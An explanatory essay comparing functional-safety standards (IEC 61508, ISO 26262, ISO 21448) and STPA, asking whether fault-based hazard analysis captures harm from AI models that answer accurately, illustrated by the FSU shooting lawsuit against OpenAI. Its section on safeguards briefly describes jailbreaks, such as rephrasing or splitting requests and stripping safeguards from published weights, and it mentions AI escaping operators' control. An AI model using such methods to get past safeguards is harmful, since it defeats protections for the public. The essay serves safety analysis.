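# Hazards from malfunction and hazards from AI models that perform capably

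## What hazard, failure and misuse mean here

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for the ways a product could hurt someone and decide what to do about them before anyone gets hurt. For machines with electronic or programmable controls, this work is called functional safety, and it deals mostly with faults: parts that break, software that departs from its specification, and functions that do less than they should. Some of the gravest risks that researchers attribute to large AI models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, come instead from models that do what the user asks and do it well. Methods for finding faults may not find those risks, or even provide a place to record them.

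Two cases show the difference. In the first, a driver brakes at a red light, but the car does not slow down and hits a cyclist. A part may have broken, such as a seal that cracked and let the brake fluid out. Or every part may be intact, but the system still fails to meet a requirement because the specification requires full braking force at any speed and a programming error stops the control software from applying it below 10 km/h. In both versions, the car has an identifiable fault, and repairing it removes the danger.

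In the other case, a person planning to attack a crowd asks a language model (an AI program that answers questions in ordinary prose) what time of day a certain building is busiest. The model answers correctly, and the attacker goes there at that hour and kills people. An investigator who examined the model would find no fault in it. The answer was accurate and was what the user wanted, and the same answer helps many people who ask because they want to avoid queues. If the developer's specification asks for accurate answers to questions about public places, the model met it.

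The braking case is made up, but the other closely resembles a real one. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that the widow of one of the dead is suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. She alleges that the accused, a student at the university, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. State authorities say that ChatGPT also gave him information about guns and ammunition. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions", with information that anyone could find in public sources.

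The lawyers are arguing over whether there was a defect at all. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a federal court in September 2026 that it could not have known what the gunman planned. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued a month later that chatbots carry no liability for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. The victims' families and survivors have since amended several of their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those as well. The widow says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to let someone know that police might need to investigate, which is a claim about a missing requirement. Florida's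 prosecutors also seem to be examining what ChatGPT was required to do. Fortune (2026) reported that they had subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, which is roughly what an engineer would ask for to find out whether a system had broken a rule it was supposed to keep.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The common vocabulary for such cases comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, gives a gas release, a fire and a loss of buoyancy as examples in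 its entry *Hazardous Event*. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The probability in that last definition depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the car, the hazard is a heavy object moving at speed, and the hazardous event occurs when the pedal does nothing. Exposure depends on how often someone is in the way, and the cyclist may still have time to swerve. The same terms apply to the language model. The hazard is its ability to supply information useful to an attacker, and the hazardous event occurs when an attacker gets the answer. The people in the building are exposed, and a guard at the door might still stop the attacker.

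None of these definitions mentions a fault. A note in the *hazard* entry of Electropedia, the IEC's dictionary (2013), lets engineers name hazards after their origin or the harm they expect, as in electric shock hazard, crushing hazard or drowning hazard. A swimming pool is therefore a drowning hazard even when nothing is wrong with it. AI researchers have adopted much the same usage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Both cases therefore contain a hazard under the broad definitions. The model is excluded only under a narrower definition, such as that of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which counts only harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

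Some engineers state risk as a single quantity. *Definitions and Terminology*, a textbook chapter on the vocabulary of system safety, defines it as the expected value of the severity of harm, and traces the idea to a paper that the mathematician Abraham De Moivre wrote in 1711. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, then

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Suppose a defect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring one person and a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring twenty. The risk is 0.001 + 0.0002, or 0.0012 expected injuries. The chapter cautions that different kinds of harm may not be comparable, in which case risk is a list of values rather than one number, and that averages mislead where rare extreme events matter most. The formula has no term for the cause of the harm, so it can cover harm from a broken seal or from a model's correct answer, if someone can supply the probabilities.

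The same chapter also considers defining a system hazard as anything about a system that, together with some state its surroundings could plausibly reach, is enough to cause an accident. The objection is that this would make every routine airline flight a hazard, since an aircraft can fly into a storm. *Definitions and Terminology* therefore refines the definition to exclude states that inevitably follow from operating the system as intended. This is sensible for aircraft, because a list of hazards that includes "flying" isn't useful. But it would also exclude the language model, because the danger lies in its answering questions correctly, which is its intended operation.

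### Fault, error and failure

A fault is a defect in an item, such as the crack in the brake seal, whether or not it has done any harm yet. The crack is a fault even while the seal still holds its fluid, because it would cause the brakes to fail under some conditions.

*Definitions and Terminology* defines an error as a departure from what is normal or specified at some stage of a system's life, and the exact meaning depends on the stage. A programmer's mistake is an implementation error, which means that the finished system does not meet its design specification. A design can also fail to meet the requirements, and a mechanic can introduce a fault or leave a known one unrepaired. The requirements themselves can be wrong if they do not match the world in which people use the system.

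A failure is the loss of an item's ability to perform a required function within specified limits, as when a driver presses the brake pedal and the car does not slow. Engineers call a failure dangerous if it makes continuing to operate the system substantially riskier, so the term covers the loss of a car's brakes but not its radio.

In the braking case, the fault leads to the failure, the failure to the collision, and the collision to the injury, and an analyst can trace this sequence from either end. With the language model, the sequence has no starting point, because no defect precedes the answer and the model loses no function by giving it. The closest candidate for a fault is a mistake in the requirements, because the developer wrote them without thinking of attackers, and the widow's complaint is roughly of this kind.

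A cause of an accident is not always a fault. *Definitions and Terminology* calls one thing a necessary causal factor of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Any accident has many such factors, and engineers identify some of them as faults by comparing them with a specification. The model's answer could therefore be a necessary causal factor without being a fault. It could also fail the causal test, which is why OpenAI's remark about public sources matters. If the attacker would have learned the busy hour from a poster on the wall, the answer changed little. In the AI literature, "uplift" means the increase in a person's chance of achieving a harmful end that is due to the model, and it can be zero.

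### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. General-purpose means that one model does many kinds of work, whereas an older system might only rank search results or play chess. Developers first have the model learn patterns from very large amounts of data, then refine its abilities and behaviour with further training. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a model can lose the label without changing. For hazard analysis, a model's breadth matters as much as its strength. An engineer can list what a brake must do because it has one job, but a model that writes working code will also help to write malware, and it has no separate component for writing malware.

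A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using a model's harmful capabilities. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. They can also check who holds an account and monitor use after release. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers usually combine several measures. An interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes it as protection against both misuse and malfunction. Unlike a brake repair, which removes the fault, a safeguard commonly leaves the dangerous ability in the model. The evidence available to safeguards is also thin.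 In a statement that appears in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, OpenAI says its safeguards are meant partly to detect harmful intent, but a question about when a building is busy shows no such intent.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but others just rephrase a request or split it into small steps that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that both of these simpler methods still sometimes work, although attacks have become harder. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people can often remove the safeguards instead of using a jailbreak. An attacker also doesn't need a jailbreak to ask a question that no safeguard was meant to stop. The question about the student union was of this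 kind, as Martin reports the complaint.

### Where malfunction fits among the risks of AI

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or deliberate misuse, means using a system to cause harm, for example through fraud with cloned voices, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. (Safety standards also use "misuse" in a milder sense, for the predictable ways in which ordinary people use a product wrongly.) Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as invented facts and flawed code, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks arise from wide use across society and include disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

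Malfunction is one of three categories, and much of the harm in the other two doesn't require it. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that is useful to both defenders and attackers. A model that takes over a junior writer's work does so because it writes well enough. The boundary is unclear when a model helps an attacker whom its developer wanted it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user", and the attacker is a user, so the model has operated as its user intended but not as its developer did.

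Whether anyone means harm is a separate question from whether anything has failed. Engineers have long used "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for hostile action. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) discusses the trouble Chinese engineers have because their language uses one word, *anquan*, for both. It adopts a short definition in which safety is about whether the system will harm its environment, and security is about whether the environment will harm the system. Zhao acknowledges that this definition is incomplete. One reason is the case of the attacker with a chatbot, where the attacker and the victims are both part of the environment and the system is undamaged. Zhao counts misuse as a security concern, and the British government seems to agree. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with criminal misuse as part of its central mission.

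Taking the two matters separately gives four combinations. The train and the vehicle camera below adapt examples from Zhao.

| | No adversary | Adversary present |
|---|---|---|
| **The system fails** | A seal cracks and a car does not brake | A cyberattack makes a train's brakes fail |
| **The system works** | A vehicle's camera system, with nothing broken, misses a pedestrian because of the limits of its performance | A language model correctly answers a question from someone planning an attack |

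"Works" means only that nothing has broken and the system does what its specification asks. A system can work in this sense and still be bad for the people it affects, as the camera is for the pedestrian. A system that "fails" can still be competent. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would belong in the upper row because it had departed from what they intended, even though escaping might take considerable skill. A jailbreak spans both rows of the right-hand column, since the safeguard fails while the model behind it works.

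Engineers built fault-oriented analysis for the upper row, especially its left-hand cell, where a part breaks and nobody intended harm. The lower row, where the system works, also contains hazards under the definitions in ISO/IEC's guide, and some of them may be very large. Can an analysis that starts from faults represent them?

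## How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 tie danger to malfunction

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Only ISO 26262 defines hazards as malfunctions, though people often describe both standards that way. In IEC 61508, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and engineers consider malfunction later, when they decide how reliable a protective system has to be. A language model that helps an attacker by answering correctly could therefore at least be listed as a hazard under IEC 61508.

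### Two definitions of a hazard

IEC 61508 starts from the "equipment under control", which is the machine or plant whose hazards the engineers want to reduce. The textbook chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes the standard's rule that engineers must look for the hazards of the equipment and its control system "under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances". These include fault conditions, foreseeable misuse and malevolent action. A circular saw that is running normally therefore belongs in the analysis, because it can still cut off a finger.

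ISO 26262 starts from an "item", the vehicle system or group of systems under analysis. A Korean glossary of the standard's terms, *ISO 26262 용어*, reproduces the 2018 definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or any behaviour the designers did not intend. A note limits the definition to this series of standards and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general meaning, so the narrowing was deliberate. ISO 26262 also restricts harm to injury to people and damage to their health, while IEC 61508 includes damage to property and the environment.

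ISO 26262 restricts its scope in the same way. It excludes fire, electric shock and toxic substances unless a malfunction of a safety-related system directly causes them. A battery fire caused by a faulty charging controller is within scope, but one caused by a rock puncturing the battery is not.

ISO revised the standard in 2018, and a marked-up copy of Part 1, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), shows the changes to the vocabulary. Both editions restrict the standard to malfunction. Part 1 of the 2011 edition also excluded "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. The committee deleted that sentence from Part 1, but the exclusion remains in the 2018 scope of Part 3, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers hazard analysis. The deletion therefore did not widen the standard, though a reader who checks only Part 1 could conclude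 that it did.

Some of the other edits tied failure more closely to faults. The 2011 edition defined a failure as the end of an element's ability to perform a function as required, and a note added that an incorrect specification is a source of failure. The 2018 edition defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has shown itself, and ISO deleted the note. The note would have helped someone who complains, like the widow in the Florida case, that a requirement was missing. The practical effect may be small, since engineers can still treat a mistake in a specification as a kind of fault. ISO has since marked both parts for revision.

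### An overheating reactor under IEC 61508

The cybersecurity chapter uses the example of a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. If too much reactant flows in, the temperature can rise to a dangerous level. In this example, experience shows that this happens no more than once a year. The other frequencies below are illustrative.

The equipment under control is the reactor with its pumps and pipes. The hazard is a hot, reacting mixture in a closed vessel, and the hazardous event is the vessel bursting. The reaction gives off heat even when everything works as designed, and the extra heat might come from a stuck valve, an operator's mistake or an unusually warm day. An engineer lists the hazard in all of these cases.

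Engineers next estimate the risk. In principle this is the expected loss, but as *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains, it is often hard to spread the loss across all the possible outcomes, so engineers use the worst case as a conservative substitute. Here the worst case is that the burst kills a worker. If one overheating in ten would kill a worker without any protection, the unprotected frequency is 0.1 deaths per year, or one every ten years.

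The engineer compares this with the tolerable risk, the risk people are prepared to accept in the circumstances. IEC 61508 does not give a figure for it, so regulators and companies must set one. If the company will tolerate one death in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 per year, the reactor's risk is 500 times the tolerable level.

The best response is to redesign the reactor so that there is less risk to begin with, for instance by keeping less reactant in the vessel. Where redesign isn't enough, engineers add a safety function, which protects against a specific hazardous event by bringing the equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. In the chapter's example, sensors measure the temperature, and when it gets too high a controller shuts off the inflow and opens vents so that the contents can expand into a larger space. The engineer must also check whether the safety function creates a hazard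 of its own. Opening the vents at the wrong moment might create one, and the plant could then need another safety function.

Malfunction enters at this point. The safety function will sometimes fail when the reactor needs it, and the chance of this is its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. If $F_{np}$ is the frequency of harm with no protection and $F_t$ is the tolerable frequency, the average PFD must satisfy

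$$PFD_{avg} \le \frac{F_t}{F_{np}} = \frac{0.0002}{0.1} = 0.002$$

So the function may fail in at most one overheating in 500. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that the equipment calls on no more than once a year, which IEC calls low-demand functions, the bands are these:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
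|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

A PFD of 0.002 falls in SIL 2. Other protection can lower the SIL that the function needs. Suppose the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten and does not depend on the sensors or the controller. The frequency of harm without the safety function is then 0.01 per year, so the electronic function needs a PFD of only 0.02, which falls in SIL 1.

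The introduction to Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) limits how low a failure target engineers may set for a single electronic safety system. The lowest average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) they may aim for is 0.00001, the bottom of the SIL 4 band. IEC regards this as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. For functions that act more than once a year, or continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead, and the lowest target is $10^{-9}$.

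The integrity level applies to the safety function, not to the reactor, which is as hot and reactive as it was before anyone installed the sensors. The reactor's danger enters the calculation as $F_{np}$, which can be large even if no part of the reactor ever breaks. An AI model's safeguards resemble a safety function in this respect.

### Random and systematic failures

Parts wear out, and nobody can predict exactly when a particular valve will stick. IEC 61508 calls these random hardware failures. Engineers can measure how often they happen by watching many copies of the same part. The failure rate, as ISO defines it, is the probability density of failure divided by the probability that the part has survived so far:

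$$\lambda(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the density of failures at time $t$ and $F(t)$ is the probability that the part has failed by then. Engineers usually assume $\lambda$ is constant, which means an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. With a constant rate, $F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is roughly $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small.

This gives a quick estimate of the PFD. A safety function that the plant seldom needs can fail without anyone noticing, and it stays failed until the next test. If technicians test it every $T$ hours, the chance that it is already broken rises from zero just after a test to about $\lambda T$ just before the next one. The average is

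$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose the sensors, controller and valves together have one hidden dangerous failure per million hours. If they are tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044. That is within the SIL 2 band but above the 0.002 the reactor needs, so a SIL 2 label alone would not make the reactor safe enough. Testing every three months lowers the PFD to about 0.0011.

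Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. If a programmer types 210 degrees instead of 120 as the temperature limit, the safety function will fail every time the reactor reaches 120 degrees, in every plant that uses the program. Installing a new controller with the same program would not help, because the fault does not come from wear. The programming error that kept a car's brakes from working below 10 km/h also caused a systematic failure.

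Failure rates from a parts catalogue do not cover such a mistake. The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but lets engineers claim the target figure if they have met all the standard's requirements. The requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults rest on experience and judgement. A PFD of 0.002 for the valve can therefore come from counting failures, while the same figure for the software in the same function is largely a convention that work done to a certain standard is assigned a certain number.

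Adding a second copy of a component doesn't always help, because both copies may fail together. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. This works if one sensor drifts. If both drift in the same direction by about the same amount, they continue to agree and the system detects nothing. In mathematical terms, two failures $A$ and $B$ are dependent when

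$$P_{AB} \neq P_A \times P_B$$

If each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of having failed, and the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, that chance rises to about 1 in 900.

### Unintended braking under ISO 26262

An analysis under ISO 26262 begins with the item definition, a description of what the system does and what it connects to. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera and a radar detect obstacles, and a controller commands full braking if a collision seems close. The definition would give the speeds at which the function operates, the sensors it relies on and how the driver can override it. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, warns that a weak item definition leads to an analysis that misses ways the vehicle's functions can malfunction and cause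 harm.

Engineers then look for malfunctions, commonly by applying guidewords to the function. Each guideword describes a way the function can depart from what the designers wanted. "No" describes a car that doesn't brake for an obstacle, "too little" one that brakes weakly, "too late" one that brakes after it should have, and "unintended" one that brakes hard on an empty road.

A malfunction is more dangerous in some situations than in others, so the engineers combine it with driving situations, and each combination is called a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights going out at night on a winding country road, where the same failure would hardly matter at noon.

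Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may well not survive. Exposure runs from E0, for situations so unlikely that they can be ignored, to E4, for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time or occur on almost every trip. Controllability describes whether the people involved can react in time to avoid the harm. It runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten people could avoid the harm. The people involved include those outside the car, such as a driver behind who has to stop or steer away.

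A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The table follows a simple pattern when none of the ratings is zero. Add the three numbers, and 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. For a car that suddenly brakes at full force without reason, the ratings might be:

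| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway at 120 km/h with traffic behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Wet bend on a country road at 80 km/h | S3 | E3 | C2 | ASIL B |
| Car park at 10 km/h | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |

Engineers can disagree about these ratings. One who thinks drivers spend less than a tenth of their time on a motorway with another car close behind would rate exposure as E3, which would lower the result to ASIL C.

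The engineers use the ratings to write a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake at full force unless there is an obstacle or the driver asks for it". The goal takes the highest level among the events it covers, which here is ASIL D. They then plan how to meet it, perhaps by having the controller withhold full force until the camera and radar readings agree. For ASIL D, Part 5 of the standard suggests that random hardware failures should violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

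In the rating, the engineers assume that the malfunction happens, judge how bad it would be, and use that judgment to set how rare it must become. They never estimate how often it happens. Exposure also depends on the malfunction, since ISO defines it as being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". In the reactor calculation, by contrast, the frequency of overheating was an input, and the overheating could have any cause.

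A car might also brake at full force on the motorway because a pedestrian has run into the road, and be hit by a driver following too closely. The speeds and injuries may be the same as in the first row of the table, but the designers intended the braking, so it is not a hazard under ISO 26262. This is probably the right result for emergency braking, because the alternative was to hit the pedestrian. Engineers can still ask whether the car should brake a little earlier and more gently, but that is a question about nominal performance, which the standard does not cover.

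The same limit applies to a language model. If its function is to answer questions about public places, the guideword "no" leads to a refusal, "too late" to a slow reply, and others to wrong or incomplete answers. None of them leads to a correct answer that tells an attacker when a building is busiest. An analyst could add the guideword "to the wrong person", but that answer would count as a malfunction only if the developer had already specified in the design who should receive it.

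### Why the boundary lies at malfunction

ISO's scope clauses do not explain why it excluded nominal performance, so the reasons must partly be inferred. One seems to be that other standards already covered it. The 2011 edition excludes nominal performance "even if dedicated functional performance standards exist", and gives brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples. A brake standard can specify how quickly a car must stop, which leaves ISO 26262 to deal with the chance that the car fails to do so. IEC 61508 has a similar division, since it does not cover electric shock from the electronic equipment itself.

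Companies also divide the work. Under ISO 26262, the customer and supplier agree on which of them carries out each activity and what evidence they exchange. A radar supplier can show that its radar meets the specification it was given, but it isn't responsible for the carmaker's decision to start braking at 40 metres instead of 60.

Limiting a safety standard to malfunctions is sound only if someone covers the other hazards. Engineers had long experience of how good brakes perform, but much less with cameras that have to recognise every kind of pedestrian in every kind of weather. ISO later wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise without a fault.

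Malfunctions are also easier to test for. A malfunction is a departure from design intent, so a tester can compare what the car did with what the designers wanted and record a pass or a fail. For example, a tester can check whether the car ever brakes at full force on an empty test track. Whether it brakes well enough for every road it will meet is a much less definite question, and no list of tests would obviously settle it.

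The difficulty of quantifying dangers of normal operation is not by itself a reason for IEC 61508 to leave them out. A method built around malfunction makes good use of failures that engineers can count, such as how often valves stick. But the standard also covers software mistakes, most of which have no measurable failure rate, by requiring careful work instead of a measured probability. It could in principle treat some dangers of normal operation the same way.

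### The third edition of IEC 61508 and AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC circulated a draft of the third edition for voting in February 2025. According to the catalogue entry for the new Part 1, IEC (2026), the final vote closed on 13 November 2026 and the standard was still in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, an industry body whose members help revise the standards, gives early 2027 as the publication date.

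The new edition covers AI explicitly but briefly. In the voting draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the scope clause sorts software into "technology classes", which a note connects with the term "artificial intelligence". The classes follow a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Class I is software that engineers can develop and check with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II software, but engineers can identify further methods to cover what the standards lack. For class III software, nobody can yet identify such methods.

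The draft applies on its own to class I software and, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. It does not cover class III software in the same way, and mentions it only in a note that lets engineers apply integrity levels to the hardware it runs on. A company could thus show that a computer running a class III model rarely breaks down, but the standard would give it no way to make the same claim about the model's behaviour. The final draft of Part 4 still defines all three classes, and IEC has put the guidance on data-driven systems in a separate annex in Part 3.

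These provisions cover AI that performs all or part of a safety function, such as a neural network that monitors the reactor's temperature and controls the vents. The concern is that the network will miss overheating or open the vents for no reason, and both are malfunctions. A language model that gives an attacker a correct answer is not performing a safety function. If IEC 61508 covers it at all, it would be as equipment under control, like the reactor, and the technology classes do not apply to it in that role.

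## Hazards that arise without any fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe as long as it works. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF; ISO, 2022), covers cases where that assumption fails. Nancy Leveson of MIT had already developed a broader method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem and applies to any kind of system. Both methods find hazards in systems where nothing has broken, but STPA comes considerably closer to covering the case of a language model that correctly answers an attacker's question.

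### Functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448

ISO's new definition of a hazard replaces "malfunctioning behaviour" with "hazardous behaviour". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the definitions of risk and safety stayed the same, so ISO widened only the range of causes.

The cause ISO added is functional insufficiency, which can lie in a system's specification or its performance. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its specification doesn't fully define the distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either kind can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific feature of the driving scenario, activates it. In another of ISO's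 examples, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the car's poor recognition, and the trigger is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

Suppose that a car is heading west at 50 km/h on a clear evening, with the sun just above the road, and that its emergency braking relies on a camera. In ordinary light the software recognises a pedestrian 40 metres away. Against the sun the image loses contrast, and the software doesn't recognise her until she is 10 metres away. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the distance it needs to stop is

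$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.3 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 16 \text{ metres}$$

The car needs 6 more metres to stop and hits her at about 36 km/h. The figures are made up, but the formula is standard. A technician who took the car apart would find a clean lens, a sensor within its rated limits, software that matches its design, and good brakes.

An ISO 21448 analysis can still describe what happened. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in front of a low sun ahead of the car. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which analyses such errors in AI-based driving systems, counts the missed object as part of the trigger, along with the weather or anything unusual about the object's appearance. The trigger activates the camera system's limitation, so the car doesn't brake in time. ISO also lists kinds of remedy. The carmaker can modify the system, perhaps by adding a radar; restrict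 the function, perhaps to lower speeds when the sun is in front; or have the car hand control back to the driver.

This hazard arises without a fault, but the car still falls short because its camera detected less than it needed to. A more capable camera would make the car safer. The same is true of the car that brakes needlessly for a road sign, since it does so only because it is bad at telling signs from vehicles. The language model that gives an attacker the time when a building is busiest has no such shortfall, and making it more accurate would only make its answer more useful to the attacker.

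ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it treats the two separately because they call for different measures. Checking software against its specification will catch a mistyped temperature limit, but not the specification's failure to account for sunsets.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Nobody can list every situation a car will meet. ISO therefore sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the camera, the four areas might contain these:

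| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian crosses at noon in clear view | A pedestrian crosses in a costume nobody tested, and the camera recognises her |
| **Hazardous** | A pedestrian crosses with low sun behind her | A pedestrian crosses behind a spray of water that scatters the headlights, and nobody has thought of this |

The engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios less likely to cause harm, and to find the unknown ones so they can deal with those too. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cautions that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario, such as driving home into the sun, may matter more than a thousand rare ones.

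To estimate the risk of a known scenario, engineers need to know how often the trigger coincides with someone being in the way. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the car in 1% of driving minutes, and the sun is low and straight ahead in 2% of them. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1 minute out of 5,000. But people walk home around sunset. If pedestrians cross in 3% of the low-sun minutes, the two coincide three times as often. ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for such dependence if they use exposure to argue that the risk is low.

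Unknown scenarios are harder, because an engineer can't calculate the frequency of something nobody has thought of. One approach is to drive a long way and see what happens. ISO gives as an example of a validation target a test run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour. If hazardous behaviour occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the engineers need

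$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad T \ge \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

To show that a car's camera misses a pedestrian less than once in 100,000 hours, testers need 300,000 hours without a miss, or about 34 years for one car driven day and night. The result holds only if the test roads resemble the roads customers will use. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that ISO suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are.

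ISO's definitions are also circular, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). ISO's text and diagrams present hazardous behaviour as behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that comes from a functional insufficiency, but ISO defines both the hazard and the insufficiency in terms of hazardous behaviour. This probably causes few problems in practice for driving, since everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit people. It matters more for language models, because people disagree about which answers are hazardous. An analyst who decided that the attacker's answer was hazardous behaviour could call the specification insufficient for allowing it, and the definitions would provide no way to show that he was wrong.

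ISO is revising the standard and began a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. Its catalogue lists a second edition that will replace the 2022 one. The catalogue entries for both editions give the same scope, including the same exclusions. This is weak evidence about the final text, because the draft is at an early stage and the committee may have carried over the old wording.

### How STPA works

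The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars once brought ferries in Washington State to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as a parked car does on a ferry. The cars were stuck aboard until enough tow trucks arrived. No part had failed, and each device had done what its designers specified.

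Leveson and Thomas argue that such losses come from the way parts interact, and that engineers prevent them by constraining the behaviour of the whole system. An analysis begins with the losses, which are any outcomes the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a failed mission or leaked information. The analysts then look for hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than ISO/IEC's guide does. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance.

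The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a set of rules and a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. In an aircraft's automatic braking system, the controller is a computer, the control action is to apply the brakes, and the feedback includes the speed of the wheels. The pilots control the computer, and air traffic control directs the pilots.

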